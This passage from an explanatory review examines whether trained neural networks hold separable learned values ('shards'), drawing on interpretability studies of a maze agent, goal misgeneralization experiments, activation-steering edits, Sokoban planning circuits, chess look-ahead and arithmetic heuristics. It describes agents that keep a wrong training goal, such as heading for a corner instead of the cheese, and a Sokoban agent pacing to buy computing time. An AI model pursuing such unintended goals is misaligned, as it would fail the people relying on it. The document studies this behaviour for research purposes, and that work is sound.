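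Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a maze network from the same family in mazes they drew by hand. They considered whether the mouse might treat the top-right corner as a stop on the way to the cheese. In one maze, they placed the mouse in that corner and the cheese at the bottom left, with a straightforward path between them. The network gave a probability of about 51 percent to moving down and less than 10 percent to moving left, toward the cheese. This is evidence against the corner being a stop on the way, but they tested it in only one maze.

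Before Turner's team released its results, Turner listed the team's questions in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* and invited readers to record their own answers. The team members had also written down predictions, which Turner promised to publish later. Readers disagreed widely about what was inside the network, giving probabilities from 0.5 to 80 percent that it planned toward a single goal.

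The readers were better at predicting behavior. One gave a probability of 90 percent that the mouse would take the cheese more often when it was close to the corner in a straight line, and about 70 percent to each of the two effects of distance from the decision square. The same reader gave 92 percent to the cheese attracting the mouse more when it was fewer steps from the corner, but with the other distances held fixed, it attracted the mouse less. Another reader, who had heard a little about the results, expected the mouse to head right in general and to go to the cheese once it was within about five squares of it, but Grietzer and Turner found that the effect of distance was fairly smooth.

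That reader reasoned from the network's design, not from shard theory. The network is convolutional, so it applies the same small pattern detectors all over the image, and such a network can easily learn a rule like "go to nearby cheese". Since people can predict context-dependent behavior from the network's design, a correct forecast of it is only modest support for shard theory. Another reader suggested that forecasters also record what they would expect if a particular assumption of theirs were false. Otherwise, someone whose forecast fails can keep the assumption and blame something else.

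### Would a stronger learner find the cheese?

A commenter on Grietzer and Turner's analysis argued that the network was too weak to teach us much about more capable agents. The commenter expected that as performance improved, a model of the mouse as a consistent cheese-seeker would become simpler and more accurate, and would be better than the shard description by the time the mouse reached human-level ability.

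Turner replied that the network was strong enough for its task. It reached the cheese in nearly every training maze, and so did a network with a quarter as many channels in each layer. Turner also offered to bet against the broader prediction and thought even GPT-4 was better described as having shards.

The commenter then proposed a test: training DreamerV3 on the same mazes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3 as a general reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a learned world model, and the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. The mouse in the earlier tests had reached the cheese about 69 percent of the time. The commenter offered even odds that DreamerV3 would exceed 90 percent, and gave it about a 20 percent chance of exceeding 99 percent. Turner expected it to learn faster but still miss the cheese sometimes. A result above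 90 percent would surprise Turner somewhat, and one above 99 percent a great deal.

Nobody seems to have published the result of such a test. The result would also have settled less than one might expect from the odds. Turner said that neither outcome would much affect shard theory for language models, since developers don't train them with such elaborate algorithms. A mouse that always found the cheese could have a single cheese shard that is active everywhere, and it would then behave like an agent with a single goal. The test would mainly have shown whether a different learning method, given the same ambiguous training, favors the cheese over the corner.

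The commenter also predicted that a slightly different training set would produce a pure cheese-seeker, and suggested scattering the possible cheese positions over 25 random squares. Turner agreed that this had a good chance of making the cheese attractive throughout the maze, but doubted that most small changes would. The commenter also suggested using both the top-right and bottom-right corners. When asked where a mouse trained this way would go if it missed the cheese, Turner leaned toward "somewhere far to the right", but could also imagine a separate shard for each corner. Shard theory didn't determine the answer, even with the training history fully specified.

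### How much variety training needs

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a similar game where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. They put it elsewhere in a share of the training mazes, which they varied from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With standard training, the agents kept going to the corner until about 10 percent of the mazes had cheese elsewhere. In another game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, agents learned to follow the cheese instead of the dish when the two were apart in about 1 percent of training.

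An agent can keep a wrong goal after training partly because the goal rarely lowers its score. Suppose success in a maze is worth at most 1 point and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 points per maze on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible score, training may never correct the mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this result, which shows that training can leave a wrong goal in place but doesn't show that training will produce one.

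Some training methods look for mazes where the agent scores far below the best possible score, then train on those mazes more often. A corner-seeking agent does badly when the cheese is elsewhere, so these methods repeat such mazes. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all of the methods produced cheese-seekers when 1 percent of the original mazes had cheese elsewhere. When the most advanced method could calculate the best possible score exactly, it worked in all three games tested, at every share above zero. When it had to estimate that score from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than standard training in the game with keys and chests.

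The commenter was right that changing the training can remove the mouse's divided behavior, although standard training may need more than a slight change. The shift was gradual. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese around a single maze, agents with better training reached it in a larger share of positions. An agent that pursues the cheese in only some places may therefore be partway toward a more general goal.

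### Goals left over from earlier training

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) comes closer to testing shard theory's claims about training history. Brown and Young trained agents to find an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes, then trained some of them again with a different object. Afterwards, they put each of 108 agents in mazes with two objects and counted how often it reached each one first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, using 100 mazes per pair.

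The agents mostly chose consistently between objects, although nothing in training had required them to. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and turned the scores into probabilities as the additive formula for shards does. If *A* scores one point more than *B*, the agent should choose *A* over *B* 73 percent of the time. If *B* also scores one point more than *C*, the agent should choose *A* over *C* 88 percent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7 percent of the held-out pairs. We would expect this result from an agent with one utility function over objects and some randomness in its choices. Shard theory's additive formula also predicts it if each object's pull is the same whatever else is in the maze.

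Earlier rewards also affected the scores. Agents continued to value the color and shape of their first object after training on a second, even if the second object had neither. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more, and they learned to value the second object's new feature less than they otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model of training. Each feature (a color or shape) has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises its features' values until they add up to a fixed target. Suppose the target is 4, all feature values start at zero, and the agent learns about every feature equally fast.

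| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, the red ring is already worth 2 when the second stage begins, because the agent values red. The second stage splits the remaining 2 points between red and ring. The finished agent therefore values crosses more than rings, although its most recent training rewarded rings. It would choose a black cross over a black ring 73 percent of the time.

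The full model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others and for training on one feature affecting the value of another. It has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by 298 agents whose networks have 4.8 million weights each. Brown and Young fitted these numbers to agents trained in one stage. The model then predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages better than the alternatives they tried, including one based only on the last stage. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so most of the effect comes from which objects an agent trained on rather than when it trained on them.

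Training history clearly helps predict how these agents behave in new situations, which counts against inferring an agent's utility function from its latest reward. A supporter of the rational-agent model can still say that each agent has one utility function, built up by training in stages. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one random start per agent, so the details may not hold for other training setups. In their mazes, shape usually mattered more than color. But an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time, favoring color over shape.

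The consistent scores are compatible with the cheese-seeking mouse's dependence on distance. Brown and Young averaged over 100 mazes for each pair of objects, which would have largely removed any effect of the objects' positions. An agent that usually prefers crosses to rings might still go to a ring whenever one is close by.

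## What editing the networks' internals shows

The mouse's choices in mazes don't show whether it has separate pulls toward the cheese and the corner or one complicated utility function. Researchers can get a different kind of evidence by changing part of the network while it runs and seeing which choices change.

### Reading, swapping and overwriting activations

The maze network passes a 64 by 64 pixel image through 15 convolutional layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones, called activations. About halfway through, one layer produces 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 channels that are each a 16 by 16 grid. Because convolutional layers treat every part of the image alike, a position in the grid roughly matches a position in the maze.

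Researchers read activations by recording them and comparing them with the image. Grietzer noticed that channel 55 was positive where the cheese was and slightly negative elsewhere. Moving the cheese to the left moved the positive patch left too. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels in this way and found 11 that tracked the cheese.

A channel could track the cheese without affecting what the mouse does. To test for an effect, researchers save the activations of the 11 channels on one maze and substitute them for the same channels' activations on a second maze. The later layers then run as usual. If these channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is in different places, the mouse should act as if the cheese were where it was in the first maze.

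Mini and colleagues tried this at the decision squares of 200 mazes. Swapping in activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the mouse's most likely move in 40 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to affect behavior mainly through the cheese's location, but they also carry other information that matters, since some moves changed even when the location was the same.

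Another version of the test measured the average change in move probabilities over all open squares in 30 mazes, and included 11 randomly chosen channels for comparison.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels, as expected, but the difference was smaller than Mini and colleagues had hoped. One reason may be that the average includes many squares where the mouse has no real choice, so a large change at a fork hardly affects it.

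Researchers can also overwrite activations with values they choose. When Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze. The edit worked best when that part was close to the route from the mouse's starting point at the bottom left to the top-right corner. Elsewhere the mouse often ignored the edit, as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

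Each edit's score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct path to the target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 for editing channel 55 and 0.695 for editing all 11 channels. Because the score is an average per move, it is not the rate at which the mouse reaches the target. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk the whole path without a detour only 1.3 percent of the time, or 2.6 percent at 0.695, though it might still reach the target after a detour.

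Real cheese at the target drew the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits they hadn't found.

### Adding and subtracting whole patterns

Some edits change the whole layer at once. With the mouse at its starting square, Mini and colleagues ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese. They subtracted the activations without cheese from those with cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. They then subtracted this vector from the activations wherever the mouse went. Across 100 mazes, this made the mouse much less likely to turn toward the cheese at the fork.

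Turner found a second vector by comparing a maze with a version in which an extra corridor led to the top-right corner. Adding this top-right vector drew the mouse to the corner in many mazes, including some where it had stopped short. When Turner subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector in the same run, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

Subtracting the cheese vector weakens the pull of the cheese, adding the top-right vector strengthens the pull of the top-right corner, and the two edits hardly interfere with each other. This is close to what researchers would need to show that a network contains pieces of value. But each edit works in only one direction, for reasons Turner couldn't explain. Adding the cheese vector doesn't make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector doesn't make it avoid the corner.

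Turner tried the cheese-vector method on 14 other networks from the same family. He had predicted with 80 percent confidence that it would work on at least half of them. It worked on all the networks that ever detoured to reach cheese, although the result was ambiguous for the network trained with a 2-by-2 area.

### Belief or desire

In a discussion of these results, a commenter asked why the team treated channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might just encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief, and a mouse with a false belief would go to the wrong place without wanting anything new.

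The team replied that different cheese-tracking channels seem to start cheese-favoring computations under slightly different conditions. For example, editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but edits to channel 42 work only in certain parts of the maze. They also replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the network attracts the mouse to a location that tracks the cheese. Any motivation has to consist of steps that are not themselves motivations, so changing where this part draws the mouse counts as changing the motivation.

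The commenter accepted that motivations consist of simpler steps, but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent with complicated plans. They would reserve the word "values" for parts that did allow such control. The team agreed that editing beliefs probably wouldn't scale to such agents, and said they were more interested in how the circuits work.

Most of the evidence seems to favor the commenter's reading of the channels. Swapping in activations from a maze with cheese near the corner made the mouse go to that spot, but swapping in activations from a maze with cheese far from the corner did not. The mouse treated the false location as it treats a real one, so whatever determines whether it pursues cheese must have used the false location. Mini and colleagues also describe the channels as passing the cheese's location to circuits that pursue it.

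The cheese vector also behaves more like perception than desire. In many mazes, subtracting it had the same effect as hiding the cheese, though in a few it didn't. A vector computed in one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its position in the first, whereas a general desire for cheese shouldn't depend on that position. If the vector carries the information that there is cheese at a certain spot to later layers, adding it would do little, because the network already has that information.

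The top-right vector may also carry a location in the image. When Turner took the vector from a small maze and added it in a larger one, the mouse went to the middle of the larger maze. A desire for the corner should have led it to the larger maze's corner. Because a small maze fills only part of the image, the location of its corner in the image might not match the corner of the larger maze.

One kind of edit could distinguish channels that encode belief from channels that encode desire, but only in an agent that uses the cheese's location in more than one way. Suppose the mouse had also been trained in mazes with a red background, where it had to avoid the cheese. If a channel encodes the cheese's location, moving its positive patch should make the mouse approach the wrong square in ordinary mazes and avoid the wrong square in red ones. If a channel encodes desire for the cheese, editing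 it should affect approach without changing what the mouse avoids. Strengthening it should make the mouse accept a longer walk to the cheese, wherever the cheese is. The original network earned reward only by reaching cheese, so it can't provide this comparison.

Shard theory allows for channels that hold beliefs, since the baby's juice shard also relies on a world model to represent where the juice is. By analogy, the 11 channels would be part of the mouse's world model, and any cheese shard would lie in the later layers that use them. The edits show that such layers exist, but not whether they contain separate parts for the cheese and the corner or a single part that compares the two.

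### An agent that collects keys and a gem

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* summarizes a newer study, a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, of an agent with more targets. The agent plays a game in which it collects up to three keys to open locks and then reaches a gem, always in the order blue key, green key, red key, gem. The network is smaller than the maze network, with five convolutional layers instead of 15.

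The experiment compared activations as the agent walked the same path toward each of four objects. The same channels were active for every object, and only their overall level of activation depended on the object. Their average levels rose and fell together along the path, with correlations of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in another.

If the level marks the target, shifting the level should change the target. In the next experiment, each object was in a different arm of a cross-shaped maze without locks. Without any shift, the agent went to the blue key first 93 percent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go to the green key first 94 percent of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key 52 percent of the time. The shifts changed the agent's destination, but it could still find its way around.

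The thesis's explanation of this edit suggests that it changed something like a belief about how far the game had progressed. Early in a game, the activations are strongly negative in regions the agent still has to visit, and they rise toward zero as it collects the objects there. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over a game. Raising all the activations makes the network's state resemble a later stage, when the blue key is gone and green is next. Without this explanation, the edit might seem closer to an edit of desire than the cheese experiments were, because it changed every position equally and so can't have given the agent any object's location.

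However, there was no good way to know beforehand which shift in the activations would lead the agent to which object. Lowering them led it to the red key, but adding only 0.3 in an earlier layer had a similar effect, with the agent choosing the red key 75 percent of the time. The thesis has no firm explanation for why lowering the activations leads to the red key.

In a further experiment, setting the activations to zero in three arms of the cross always sent the agent to the fourth, even when the objects were shuffled. These activations therefore mark places to visit rather than particular objects.

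The thesis warns that many of its edits push the network outside its normal range. Some tests changed a channel at a single position, and most of the successful changes needed values above the 99.9th percentile of what normally occurs there. Such an edit can exploit a mechanism that the network doesn't use in ordinary play. Setting activations to zero is better evidence, since zero is a normal value. The swaps in the maze network are also better evidence than the +5.5 edit, because each swapped activation came from a real run, whereas Mini and colleagues chose +5.5 by trying different values on one maze.

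The lack of separate channels for each object doesn't count much against shard theory. Three of the four objects are steps toward the gem, so the agent may value only the gem and have several pieces of cognition that help it get there. But in the cross-shaped maze, the agent went to the blue key first even though it could have walked straight to the gem. An agent that valued keys only as a means of opening locks would have skipped them. The fixed order looks more like a product of past reinforcement, as shard theory would expect, though a bag of heuristics would also explain it. The thesis studied one small network, mostly at a single point in its training, so other networks may handle several targets differently.

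### More than one circuit can fit

Even when an edit works as predicted, another explanation might have predicted the same result. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens, using networks small enough to check nearly every explanation.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. One algorithm for this checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. They give the same answers through different intermediate steps, so one might expect to learn which the network uses by examining its internals.

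Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations in two ways:

- They searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that can do the whole task when everything else is deleted. They found 85 that never made an error. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical step, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit.
- They started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested each match by swapping activations between runs and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. This gave 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

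The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network, from a median of 38 circuit readings with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the reduction leveled off after four tasks.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might be smaller in large models trained on complex data. But they also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Some of the variety may reflect redundancy. If a network computes the same thing in two places, either place can produce the result alone, and the explanations based on each are both partly right. The maze network has this kind of redundancy, since 11 channels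 track the same cheese.

Someone who only wants to steer the mouse can use any explanation that predicts the effects of edits, even if other explanations predict them equally well. But the dispute over shards is about which structure the network has. The same activations could fit either a cheese part and a corner part whose influences add up, or a single part that scores every destination and picks the best. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need an edit for which they predict different results.

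### Mappings that can fit anything

In the maze network, each position in the grid stood for a position in the maze, so matching the activations to the explanation was simple. Researchers often use more flexible matches, in which a variable such as "where the cheese is" may be spread over many neurons. They train a mapping that translates the activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm and back. Then they swap a variable between two runs and count how often the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. If it nearly always does, they conclude that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that responds to interventions the same way.

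Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. Passing this test then doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input, that for every possible output, each layer has some setting that produces it, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps.

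The mapping succeeds by performing the algorithm's computation itself, so the network need not have used the algorithm. If a layer keeps all the information about the input, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input, compute whatever the algorithm would compute, and choose activations that make the later layers give the required answer.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that this happens in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a language model should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm perfectly matched language models with random weights, although these models couldn't do the task.

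When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear mappings, which combine activations by weighted sums, the match became nearly perfect only in a fully trained model that could do the task. So a simple mapping can distinguish a network that has learned something from one that hasn't. But networks don't have to store information linearly, and there is good evidence that they store some of it in other ways. Allowing only simple mappings may therefore miss real structure, while allowing more complex ones can make it look as if a network has structure it lacks. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex the mapping should be.

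The theorem proves only that a suitable mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Even so, someone could easily "find" shards in a network by training a flexible mapping onto a list of them. For this to count as evidence, the same mapping should fail on networks with random weights and on networks whose training gave them no reason to have those shards.

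### Networks with built-in parts

Researchers can check these methods by using them on a network whose parts are already known. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to train such networks. Ordinary training computes a gradient for each example, which indicates how to change every weight to reduce the error, and changes all the weights accordingly. In gradient routing, developers choose which weights each example may change by multiplying the gradient by a mask, usually 1 where the example may have an effect and 0 where it may not. The mask affects only these changes, and the network still uses all its parts to produce an answer.

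For example, suppose a network has two identical parts whose contributions add up to the pull of each destination. Training should raise the pulls of the cheese and the corner each from 0 to 1. In ordinary training, both parts receive the same updates, so each ends up contributing 0.5 to each pull. With routing, updates for the cheese change only part 1, and updates for the corner change only part 2.

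| Network | Pull of cheese | Pull of corner |
|---|---|---|
| Either network, intact | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary training, part 1 deleted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient routing, part 1 deleted | 0 | 1 |

The two networks behave identically until someone deletes a part. Only the routed network then loses one pull and keeps the other, the result that the simplest version of shard theory predicts. But the ordinary network also has two pulls, each of which depends on its own weights. Setting the cheese weights in both parts to zero would remove the pull of the cheese. A failed deletion may therefore mean that the researcher deleted the wrong weights.

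Routing doesn't guarantee that the parts of a real network will be cleanly separated. Part 2 might learn something about cheese from examples about the corner, or come to depend on part 1's output, so developers would still have to check by deleting parts.

Ordinary networks seem somewhat modular, but researchers have measured this in ways that are hard to compare. When Grietzer set all of channel 55 to zero, the mouse sought cheese slightly less but otherwise behaved as before, so the channel was fairly specific to cheese-seeking but not essential to it. In the key-collecting agent, setting 13 of the 32 channels in a layer to zero was enough to keep the agent out of any chosen arm. Leaving one of the 13 unedited could lower the edit's success rate by as much as 25 percent.

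*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* measured the weights instead, using an agent with about 5 million of them in Craftax, a game like a two-dimensional Minecraft. Attempts to find the agent's current goal in its activations failed. Simple predictors could identify the goal from the activations, but similar predictors did just as well using only what the agent could see, and edits based on the predictors didn't change which goal the agent pursued.

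The experimenter then trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, and moved some of the changed weights back into the original. Moving 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1 percent of the total, was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy on the new reward. This is closer to editing a desire than anything in the maze experiments, since the agent's aims changed while its view of the game stayed the same. The write-up suggests that retraining mostly strengthened reflexes the agent already had, which is similar to strengthening a shard. The experimenter found no general "goal" setting that could make the agent pursue any chosen aim.

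The small number of weights doesn't show that the agent's original aims were stored just as compactly. Retraining may have added a new influence to a few weights while the original aims remained spread across the network. To measure how separate those aims were, researchers would have to remove weights until the agent stopped pursuing one aim, then check whether it still pursued the others. Doing the same to a routed agent, whose parts are known in advance, would show how large a difference to expect.

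## Whether trained networks plan or follow heuristics

An agent that chooses between actions by predicting where they will lead is doing more than reacting, so evidence of planning in a trained network would count against the bag-of-heuristics account. It would not decide between shard theory, in which shards bid to a planner, and the rational-agent model, because both include planning and differ on what ranks the plans. But if trained networks never planned, their shards could only be reflexes, like the baby's first grabs at the juice.

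### Plans in a box-pushing agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong move can make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied a type of Sokoban agent with no built-in model of the game or search procedure. The agent is a network trained by reinforcement learning that runs through its layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move.

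Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they trained linear probes, which take weighted sums of activations, on the network's activations at each square. The probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. They did far better than probes given only the board. Across the whole board, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets.

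The routes seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and when a route turned out to be blocked, the agent replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before its first move, its plans predicted its later moves better. During training, the agent began solving more levels with this extra time at about the point when its plans became readable. MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, describes an earlier study in which a Sokoban agent paced in circles at the start of a level to gain computing time, because training had encouraged this behavior.

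To test whether the plans affect behavior, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted the edit as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Layer edited | Agent walks the long route | Same edit with random patterns | Agent pushes a box along the long route | Same edit with random patterns |
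|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These edits changed the plan and left the goal alone, since the agent still put every box on a target.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the planning procedure in a similar network. They found that 59 of its 96 channels store future moves. For example, a high value in a "right" channel at some square means a box there will go right. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent.

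The procedure starts by marking squares next to boxes and targets. Small sets of weights then extend each path one square at a time, usually straight ahead. Walls produce negative values, which the same weights carry back along the path, erasing it until another route replaces it. If two routes leave the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, an agent trained on 10 by 10 boards could solve a 40 by 40 level.

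This planner is itself made of context-triggered rules, such as "if the path goes right and the next square is free, continue right". These rules are part of the network's cognition rather than its values. Simple heuristics can therefore combine to form a planner, so a network can both plan and follow heuristics.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the values in the agent's path channels don't depend on the length of the route, even though its training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, which should give longer routes lower value. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route is the first to connect a box to a target. They exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes. A utility function fitted to the agent's behavior would probably include a penalty for each step and predict its behavior well on most levels, although the agent doesn't use such a penalty to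 choose its route.

Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four more training runs. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a different kind of network that plays Sokoban. These are all small networks trained on grid games, and most have a grid-like structure that suits such games. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* reports planning-like behavior in agents that search for food among predators, but as in the two-step task, learned reactions can produce behavior that looks like planning.

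### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, normally uses a network to guide an explicit search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network receives one position and gives a probability for each legal move after a single pass through its 15 layers. It plays well enough this way to reach a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

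Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, since those were the most likely to require looking ahead. In each, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player makes the third move. The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board. If it looks ahead, the activations for the square where the third move will end should affect its choice of the first move.

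They tested this by slightly changing the board, for example by removing a piece, and copying the activations for one square from the changed board into a run on the original. In the tenth layer, copying the activations for the third move's destination lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest effect in each puzzle from any square not involved in the moves or the change averaged only 0.55.

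One component of the network seems to carry information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe also predicted the third move with 92 percent accuracy.

Jenner and colleagues don't claim the network looks ahead in every position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that it can look up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and that it considers alternative lines. But which components it uses depends on the type of position. The component that carries information back matters most when the opponent captures the piece that just moved, and much less in other patterns. So the look-ahead depends on context, but this concerns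 how the network finds good moves, not which results it favors.

### When other influences override the look-ahead

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined puzzles that the same network gets wrong. They determined the move it would choose at each layer by switching off what the later layers add. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the network would have chosen the correct move at a middle layer but output a different one. The network solved 23,601 puzzles that met the same selection criteria.

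The look-ahead worked in both solved and failed puzzles. In the failed ones, the third move's destination still affected the probability of the correct move, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in the solved ones. Most failed puzzles required sacrificing a piece, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its second output, which estimates the chance of winning, was higher for the correct move than for the chosen one in 97 percent of cases.

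Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favor safe moves. When they edited the activations to reduce the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the failed puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network solved 519 more than before but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

The training objective doesn't explain the failures. The network learns to imitate how often Leela's search visits each move, and on these puzzles the search spent an average of 93.1 percent of its visits on the correct move. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the network learned to prefer safe moves because they are usually good in ordinary games, and that it applies the same preference in positions where it fails.

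*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, by Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), describes a similar case in another Leela network. White can checkmate in one move, but the network gives that move a probability of only 28.8 percent and ranks a pawn capture higher. Lin and colleagues traced this to the network giving too much weight to a defensive consideration. They also found that the network evaluates candidate moves along largely separate pathways.

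These results are hard to reconcile with a network that comes close to maximizing its own estimate of its chance of winning in every position. They look more like what shard theory describes, where several learned influences push toward different moves and one prevails when another weakens. But safe play and sacrifices are both ways to win, so the influences may be parts of how the network pursues a single goal.

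The overrides also don't show that the network's priorities change with context. Suppose a preference for safety always adds 2 to the score of the quiet move. Look-ahead adds 3 to the score of the sacrifice in one puzzle, but only 1 in another, where the winning line is harder to find. The network then sacrifices in the first puzzle and plays the quiet move in the second, although the weight on safety is the same in both.

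### Arithmetic as a collection of rules

The best-known evidence for heuristics comes from language models doing arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found that in each middle and late layer, only about 200 neurons (1.5 percent) matter much for each operation. Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. For example, one activates in subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range.

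Suppose one rule favors answers between 150 and 180, another favors answers ending in 8, and a third favors answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 satisfies all three, so it gets the highest total score, although no single rule identifies it. Without the third rule, 158 ties with 168 and 178.

Nikankin and colleagues tested this explanation by switching off all the neurons that implement one type of rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. It didn't drop to zero, partly because several rules support each answer. In one model with earlier versions available, the rules developed gradually and were already the main source of correct answers at the earliest stage tested.

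These neurons fit the additive formula for shards well, but it would be odd to say that a neuron for answers between 150 and 180 values those numbers. The neurons all serve the same purpose, producing the correct answer, just as a chess program's opening book and endgame database both serve the purpose of winning.

The four models date from 2021 to 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. They also treat a number such as 226 as a single symbol, which makes it harder to use the digit-by-digit methods taught in school. Nikankin and colleagues point out that models that read digits separately might work differently.

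More recent work is also more cautious about ruling out exact methods. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tests which of several high-level explanations best predicts how models compare quantities. Although its title attributes the comparisons to heuristics, the paper acknowledges that its methods can't exclude exact computation and that a model may use both. The circuits discussed earlier had the same problem, since several explanations fit one network.

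The evidence from board games is also mixed. Nikankin and colleagues cite work showing that a model trained to predict legal moves in Othello does so with many heuristics. But other researchers had found that an Othello model represents the state of the board and uses this representation to choose its moves. So a network can represent the world even if it uses simple rules to compute that representation or act on it.

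### How accurate a world model has to be

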